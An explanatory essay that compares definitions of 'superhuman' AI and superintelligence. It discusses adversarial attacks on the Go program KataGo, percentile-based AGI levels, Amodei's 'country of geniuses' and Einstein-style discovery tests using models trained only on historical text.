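Three of the six cases are board games and a fourth is a video game. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its early examples were board games and that it had not looked into arithmetic, where the first electronic computers already outperformed everyone. It also suspects that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training changes it less. Poker adds a game with hidden information. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that borrowed the AI Impacts template, reports that programs for limit hold'em, a form of poker, took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to essentially unbeatable in 2015.

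The choice of endpoints can greatly change the interval. Slate Star Codex points out that Go programs beat a world champion twenty years after they were losing to children despite a large head start, but only six months after they had yet to win a game against a professional. In chess, the Wikipedia sentence that rates beginners at 800 rates the average player at 1500, and starting from the average player would shorten the distance by a third. On ImageNet, AI Impacts treats the person with a 5.1 per cent error rate as trained, while *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same person as average, calls a program superhuman only at half that error rate, and so dates the achievement to 2017. One forum participant said language models took eight months to go from "barely reasoning" to gold-medal mathematics, but this interval can't go in the table because "barely reasoning" is not a score.

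Years are also a poor unit of ability, because the pace of progress depended on the computing power programmers had. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power behind chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to more than 1,900 points, nearly the whole gap between a beginner and Carlsen. Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' strength.

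That share probably overstates the contribution of hardware. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit can attribute some of their effect to computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. Under either explanation, progress would have taken less than 49 years if computing power had grown faster or more people had worked on the algorithms. The chess timeline may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who can multiply computing power by a hundred in a few years, which chess programmers in the 1960s could not do. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be less informative if AI systems began to improve themselves.

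### A champion that amateurs can beat

Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). KataGo, a free program, later became stronger than AlphaGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo.

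KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game could continue. The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. While choosing its moves, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move, but it had no access to the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass.

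The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary exploits a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. It lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games when using 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost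 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the first author and a novice, played it twice and won both games comfortably. By the Elo formula, a program that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time should be rated about 600 points above it, and a novice should have no chance against that program. The adversary, KataGo and the novice form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which a single rating per player cannot represent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that researchers have found such cycles among other Go programs and in records of human chess.

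People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a popular Go server, according to *Human games*, the team's record of these matches. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack on several leading Go programs.

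Self-play probably gave KataGo little reason to learn about large rings of stones. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and suggests that judging them correctly would take a more complicated procedure than judging ordinary groups. An opponent who knows the weakness can create such a ring in nearly every game.

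### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after it had run for longer, along with two others. A new adversary that built larger rings won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 steps without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from taking one back.

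For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, retraining KataGo against each new adversary. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42 per cent of games to the last one at 65,536 steps. A separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the training had made some attacks harder.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large shapes. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at roughly the level of top professionals but lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring-building adversary. The team now suspects that self-play itself is the cause, because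 a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is how well it does against its usual opponents, while its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. Elo ratings measure average strength and depend on who is in the pool. If someone entered a hundred copies of the ring-building adversary in a tournament, KataGo's rating would fall sharply even though its play had not changed.

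David Wu, who created KataGo, said in the Scientific American article *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, now uses the term "typically superhuman".

The adversary's win rates don't allow a fair comparison with human champions, who never face such a test. The adversary practised against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, and a person frozen in the same way might also have habits that a weak player could exploit. But Pelrine had no special access to the server's bot, and Tseng and colleagues use a standard that avoids the problem. They call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo fails this standard, because people find the ring attacks easy to defend against once they know about them.

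The dates in the table would change under a worst-case standard. In draughts, Chinook was about as good as the best human in 1994, but it could still have lost. In 2007 researchers found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position against any opponent, so by that standard the crossing took 13 years longer. AI Impacts notes that even this strategy isn't the best in every sense, since another program might win more often against weak opponents. No such guarantee exists for Go, and none of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024 was even human-robust.

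## Whom a system must outperform to count as superhuman

A Go program can beat the world champion and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness, so "superhuman" has more than one meaning even in a single game. Superintelligence extends the idea to nearly all intellectual work, and anyone defining it has to choose which humans a system must beat, at which tasks and by how much.

### Individuals, institutions and humanity

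*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity, but it doesn't specify by how much.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets a looser requirement, that the machine greatly exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. The machine may therefore fall short in a few domains, and tasks that interest nobody don't count. But "human performance" could mean the performance of a typical person, a champion or a research institute.

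Bostrom also describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. For example, a copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines so many smaller minds that the whole vastly outperforms any existing organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The choice of test matters because a fast copy of an ordinary person may score no better than the original on an exam without a time limit.

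Some writers compare machines with all humans at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discuss systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had described artificial superintelligence (ASI) as more intelligent than all humans put together. Neither phrase specifies whether the humans are cooperating, which greatly affects what they can do.

### A ladder of percentiles

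Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace such phrases with numbers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. The performance levels above the lowest are percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

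| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

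The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision. Morris and colleagues say their placement of examples is approximate, and some placements are surprising. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level below Superhuman, although both beat champions. A calculator outperforms everyone at long division, but they put calculator software in a separate level for things that aren't AI.

A general system receives the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They hesitate to say what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high, though below 100 per cent because people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent.

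Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the split between narrow and general with five levels of generality. A system at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can operate across all of them. Telling these two levels apart still requires listing and counting the domains. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" can't be a precise property because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed allowance of time and computing power.

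### Experts with ten years and old computers

A later Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues chose groups partly because an ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which would make it hard to distinguish an individual from a collective.

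Human performance also improves with technology. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and using it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should do so in a year or less. With 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 years of human work in one year.

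Nobody will run this comparison, which Genewein and colleagues offer to illustrate what they mean. They also consider an alternative that sounds easier to test, in which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decided against it because people assisted by AI may continue to add something for a long time, which could set the bar much higher still. It also invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete, when they would still have to decide which results are worth having.

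### What forecasters count

Forecasters need a standard that someone can eventually check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asks about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Professionals are easier to identify than people who "have a skill", but AI would fail this standard if it fell short in even one occupation.

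The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. Its "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Later milestones extend the comparison to AI research and then to virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent in the group's forecasting model, a system must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional.

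Two more definitions of AGI differ in the human standard a system must meet. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building such systems, Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.

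| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | At which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | Humans, not further specified | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Match |
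| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Match |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any margin |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Match |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Better, in a tenth of the time |
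| Aguirre, full AGI | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Match |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | The 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Any margin |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap from median professional to best |

Aguirre's AGI is close to what Morris and colleagues call ASI. He calls the next step superintelligence, which means outperforming collective human expertise and is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call ASI.

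The AI Futures Project's margin is the only one in the table that specifies a distance in ability, so it requires an interval scale. Elo ratings in chess are close to one. Carlsen's best rating was 2882. If the median professional is rated 2500, the gap is 382 points, and a superintelligent chess player would need to be twice that gap above Carlsen, at 3646. Stockfish, rated 3547 in 2021, would have fallen short. If the median professional is rated 2600 instead, the requirement drops to 3446 and Stockfish meets it. Most intellectual work has no such ratings, so nobody could do this calculation for it.

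### The median of which population?

A percentile is meaningful only when the population is specified. Suppose 2% of adults can program. An AI that can write code, but worse than any programmer, is at the 98th percentile of all adults and at the bottom among programmers. An AI that matches the median programmer is at the 99th percentile of all adults, and one that matches the 90th-percentile programmer is at the 99.8th.

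The median adult in this example can't program, so an AI that can't program either would match the median adult. Matching the median human at every specialist task therefore requires very little.

Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as median human level and equate it with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues use the median of skilled adults, so Competent AGI is much harder to reach than median human level on any task that takes training. The two papers come from the same company and share two authors, Allan Dafoe and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

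Dafoe and Legg also worked on a third paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The tasks test broad faculties such as attention, memory and reasoning. Almost any adult can attempt them, so the median is informative. The median would be much less informative for surgery or tax law.

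Restricting the group to people with the skill requires a decision about who has it. In chess, the group could be everyone who knows the rules, everyone who belongs to a club or everyone with a title, and each narrower group has a higher median. Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own restriction. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

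The best chess player is known because players compete for the title, but most kinds of work have no such contest. A researcher who wants to show that a system outperforms 100 per cent of humans at such work therefore has to test a sample. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. A system could therefore outperform every human tested only because the researcher tested few people. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their example of a very strong system, and note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

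### The best person and the best at each task

When there is more than one task, "better than the best human" can mean having a higher average than any one person or outperforming the best person at each task. Suppose that a mathematician scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in law, while a lawyer scores 40 in mathematics and 95 in law. A system that scores 85 in both has a higher average than either of them, but the mathematician still beats it in mathematics and the lawyer beats it in law. To outperform the best human at each task, the system would have to beat a hypothetical person who scores 95 in both.

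Under Good's wording, a machine must outperform a composite of the best humans, since surpassing every person at every activity means surpassing the best person at each. Aguirre's wording sets the same standard, and he acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence. To convey it, he asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never tires.

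People who come close to the composite are rarer when skills are less correlated. If three skills are independent, one person in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) is in the top 1 per cent on all three. If skills tend to go together, people who excel at one are more likely to excel at the others, so the combination is more common. The figures below assume that the skills follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which each skill follows a bell curve, and that every pair has the same correlation.

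| Correlation between the skills | People in the top 1 per cent on all three |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 450 |
| 1 (everyone ranks the same on all three) | 1 in 100 |

Correlation between skills therefore makes a versatile expert much less rare. If ten skills were independent, only one person in 10^20 would be expert in all of them, so in practice nobody would be. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly one person in 100,000 would be.

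The problem with the composite remains despite these figures. Being in the top 1 per cent is far easier than being the best in the world, and the definitions cover many more than ten tasks. People also have limited time to practise specialist skills. Someone who spends 10,000 hours on the violin can't spend the same hours on surgery, so the positive correlations that psychologists find on tests of general ability may overstate how often one person excels in several professions.

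Machines need not share these correlations. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman at many. Aguirre argues that there is no single human level, both because machine abilities are uneven in this way and because people differ greatly in how well they do any given kind of cognitive work.

The economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) formalizes the requirement that a superhuman system not lose in any domain. His paper *Political economy of superhuman AI* calls a general AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its play below average. The first two conditions amount to dominance over that human.

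Ismail then proves that no such AI can exist if the human can read its code and always chooses the best reply, and the AI can't predict the human. His counterexample is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows with every turn, but whoever stops gets the larger share. In experiments with long versions, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn more than they would by stopping at once. An AI that almost always stops immediately therefore plays below average. If it continues often enough to avoid that, a human who has read its code can stop just before it does and take the larger share.

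The proof assumes that the human has access to the system's code, an advantage similar to that of KataGo's adversary, which could study a frozen opponent. Without that access, the result no longer follows. But the example shows that a definition allowing no exceptions is fragile, since a single unusual game is enough to disqualify the system.

### One system, several verdicts

An AI might reach the 95th percentile of professionals in nine tenths of all office occupations but perform worse than a beginner in the rest. Genewein and colleagues would easily count it as AGI, since it exceeds the median human on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues would call it Expert AGI if nine tenths counts as "most". It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which covers every office occupation, and Aguirre's test for full AGI. It would not meet any definition of superintelligence in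 the table.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The imagined AI might meet this definition, depending on how much of the economy is physical work and how much supervision the AI needs. According to Aguirre, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI, which does not require the AI to outperform any particular person at anything.

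Researchers have already disagreed in this way about real systems. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks and learn from examples. Morris and colleagues put the same models on the lowest level above "No AI", since a system that writes code without being reliably correct doesn't perform well enough. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use a well-educated adult as their standard, later scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent of AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Norvig and his critics agreed about much of what the models could do but disagreed about whether breadth was enough for AGI.

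Forecasters who agree on the pace of progress can still differ by years on when a system will become superhuman if they define the term differently. Suppose a system now matches the median professional at some task and improves by half a standard deviation a year. If skill follows a bell curve, the system would pass the 90th percentile in about 2.6 years, the 99th in 4.7 and the best person in a million in 9.5.

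Requiring a system to succeed at more kinds of task pushes the forecast date back further. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and the system reaches the required level on one this year and on one more each year after that. A forecaster who requires most of them, meaning six out of ten, will date AGI five years from now, while one who requires all ten will date it nine years from now. Real progress is less regular, but a definition with "every" or "all" is never met until the system reaches the required level on the slowest task.

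Forecasts that use the same label can therefore seem to disagree more than they do. In March 2025 Aguirre summarised expert forecasts as a 25 per cent chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50 per cent chance within two to five, "by some definition". He referred readers to two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, one about "weak" AGI and the other about "full" AGI. His ranges are presumably wide partly because of the difference between the two.

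The gap would be wider still for a forecaster who used one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), under which AI must perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". That forecaster would be predicting superintelligence as Morris and colleagues define it, and would seem more pessimistic about progress than someone predicting Competent AGI, even though the two might agree on every benchmark result.

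### Should humans be the reference at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to stop using human level as the target. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people think their intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots. Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, has long criticized the term AGI.

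Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He plays badly compared with the best computers, and writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. People call him good because they compare him with other people. The researchers fear that developers who measure AI against humans will test it only on human tasks and aim for a level that machines could far exceed.

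Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They don't expect one model to do everything well, because a system that specialises in predicting protein structures should do that better than one that must also fold laundry.

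Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. Elon Musk agreed with him. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides accept that real people have limits, so they disagree mainly about whether "general" allows for unlimited resources.

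The proposal also depends on comparisons with humans. A system has to "exceed humans", which raises the same question of which humans, and learning speed can only be measured as the time needed to reach a required level of skill. A system may need a day to match the median programmer and a year to match the best programmer in the world. The definition also covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. Even the verdict on Carlsen depends on a reference group, in this case chess programs.

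Comparing AI with people is still useful. Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities a key reference point because a system that had all of them would have countless applications. An employer knows roughly what a typical accountant can do, and a regulator knows what a trained chemist can do. Neither can tell much from hearing that a system learned an unnamed task twice as fast as its predecessor. Even Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference early in development.

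Their objection is strongest above the human range, where Morris and colleagues' scale gives the same level to a chess program slightly better than Carlsen and one 600 rating points better. To tell the two apart, developers have to use games between programs or a standard that doesn't depend on people, such as the solution of draughts. Most intellectual work has no equivalent of either.

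## Nobel laureates and Einstein as the standard

Biologists and novelists don't have ratings as chess players do, so people often describe how good an AI will be at such work by comparing it with a Nobel laureate or Albert Einstein.

### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses Nobel laureates as the standard in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes "powerful AI", a term he uses because he dislikes "AGI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

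He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and bases a thought experiment on it. A national security adviser learns that 50 million geniuses will appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser has to work out what they want, who controls them and how they will affect the economy.

| | Definition, 2024 | Thought experiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of one mind | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist |
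| Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed | Ten cognitive actions for each human one |
| Copies | Millions | 50 million |
| Tools | Anything a person can use or control through a computer, including laboratory equipment | The same |

Amodei lists five fields, which are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Three of them have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison can't be literal. He presumably means a different outstanding person in each field, which makes his standard a composite, like Good's. He sets a higher standard for using computer tools, where the AI must be more skilled than the most capable humans in the world.

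Speed and the number of copies can partly replace each other. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. But if each step of a proof depends on the last, extra copies help little, while extra speed helps a lot. Amodei accepts that neither makes cells grow faster, and he lists other limits, such as missing data. For example, particle physicists already have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

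Copies of one model also differ less than 50 million people do. Every copy of the Go program KataGo, for example, misjudges the same rings of stones. Ian Leslie points out in his newsletter The Ruffian that great scientists often had convictions that guided where they looked. Michael Faraday's Christian belief in a unified creation helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. A million copies with the same convictions might all look in the same place, though Amodei expects developers to specialise some of them. Fifty million copies of a model have the same knowledge as one copy, at least until they start work, which Fortune (2026) overlooked when it described the country as having "the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners".

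Amodei doubts that intelligence far above the genius level would always add much. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a forum post, quotes an interview in which he questions whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. He calls this diminishing returns to intelligence. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he uses the "country of geniuses" as a deadline for politicians, warning that AI could grow from a toy into the full country in the years that Congress can take to act.

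### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis proposed a test with Einstein as the standard. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested in February 2026 training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he explains that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve them. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target.

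The cutoff keeps the answer out of the training data. Today's language models were trained on many relativity textbooks, so a correct derivation from one of these models could be memorized.

The cutoff year matters a great deal. A system with a cutoff at the end of 1911 could read Einstein's published work on special relativity, the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and his first prediction that gravity bends light.

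A 1911 cutoff would give a model some of the hardest part of discovering general relativity, if Zahavy (2026) is right in *LLMs can't jump* about where the difficulty lies. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases. He argues that neither can explain general relativity, because Einstein had too little data for induction, and deduction can't supply its own starting assumptions. Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, which Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of. He concedes that a model could plausibly do the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions. A model with a 1911 cutoff would already have one of them, because Einstein had published it by then.

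A tester can also give away part of the discovery by asking the question. Physicists in 1911 could work on atoms, radiation or electrons, and few thought that gravity needed a new theory. If the prompt asks the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity, the tester has already chosen the problem. Huxiu's commentator considers choosing the problem the main obstacle. He argues that an AI may notice a contradiction between two theories but will look for a repair within the old framework and won't ask whether time is absolute. He bases this on how language models work and offers no experiment.

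Some computer scientists have proposed a fuller protocol that addresses part of the problem. Independent experts would choose a discovery that the developers don't know in advance and check the instructions for hints. A team would also supply results from any experiment that scientists of the period could have done.

The number of attempts needs a limit as well. If a single run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing general relativity, 5,000 runs have an over 99 per cent chance of at least one success, but about 4,995 of them will produce something else. A tester who knows the theory can pick out the right answers, but a physicist in 1911 would have needed another way to find them.

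Before Einstein finished general relativity, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than they could explain. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that general relativity gives this number without being adjusted to fit it. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gave only about 18 arcseconds. A system that calculated this figure from each of its own theories and rejected those that got it wrong would depend much less on the tester's hindsight.

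Even a perfectly controlled test would have an odd reference group. Thousands of physicists could have read the same papers, and almost none came close to general relativity. An AI that failed would have done no worse than nearly everyone who has ever lived, so failure wouldn't put it below human level. An AI that passed might still be unable to do most human work. Hassabis complains that today's systems sometimes fail at simple mathematics, and a system that found general relativity might have similar gaps.

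### Models trained only on old text

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes a version of the test tried by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift.

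The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it got no further. In most cases it failed, usually imitating the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. It failed even though the lift gave it a large hint by including much of what Einstein had to think of for himself.

The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* quotes Hassabis's question, but researchers can't use talkie to answer it because general relativity was already famous by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions as targets, including a helicopter patent from 1935 and Alan Turing's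 1936 paper on computing machines.

They did test whether talkie could learn to program, although digital computers didn't exist in 1930. They gave the model a few example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did far better, but the historical models improved slowly as they got larger.

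Keeping later knowledge out of talkie proved hard. Library records give wrong dates, and new editions of old books contain modern introductions and footnotes. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and Zhang adds that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Levine and colleagues also used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers while they trained it to hold conversations, and they admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour.

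A model's training data can also contain too little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model whose knowledge fades gradually. Most of its later training material comes from court chronicles that end in 1820, because historians did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and finds that events become harder for them to predict around the cutoff, in some cases shortly before it. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff may therefore include little of the physics from the previous few years. If the data were only in English, as talkie's were, they would also lack most of what Einstein wrote, which was in German.

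By current standards, these models are small and trained on poor data. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Hla's result is therefore weak evidence about the best systems of 2026, which can't be tested this way because their training data includes the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling them to forget it doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

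### Tests that modern systems can take

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. Modern models can attempt these puzzles but may still recognise the discoveries behind them. Thomas Wolf suggests using a discovery so recent that the model can't have read about it. This is a clean test of the best systems until the next model's training data includes the discovery.

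Researchers can also use simulated worlds with hidden laws that appear in no book, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes. Zhang describes a roughly similar experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, though it used a familiar law, Newton's law of gravity. They gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed this law. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the team looked for the law it had found, they got a different wrong law for each system.

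*EurekaBench* (2026) finds a similar gap in systems that run their own experiments. Its tasks come from several sciences, including plasma physics and the flow of ice shelves. The AI agents predicted results more accurately than human scientists, but their explanations yielded far fewer scientific insights.

A system could pass all these tests and still produce no new theory of physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that this might be partly because the remaining theories are too complex or nobody can test them.

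### Discoveries credited to AI

In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang quotes Mullainathan, who calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't simply search by brute force. He says it also combined ideas already in the literature, and he doesn't compare the result to Einstein's leap.

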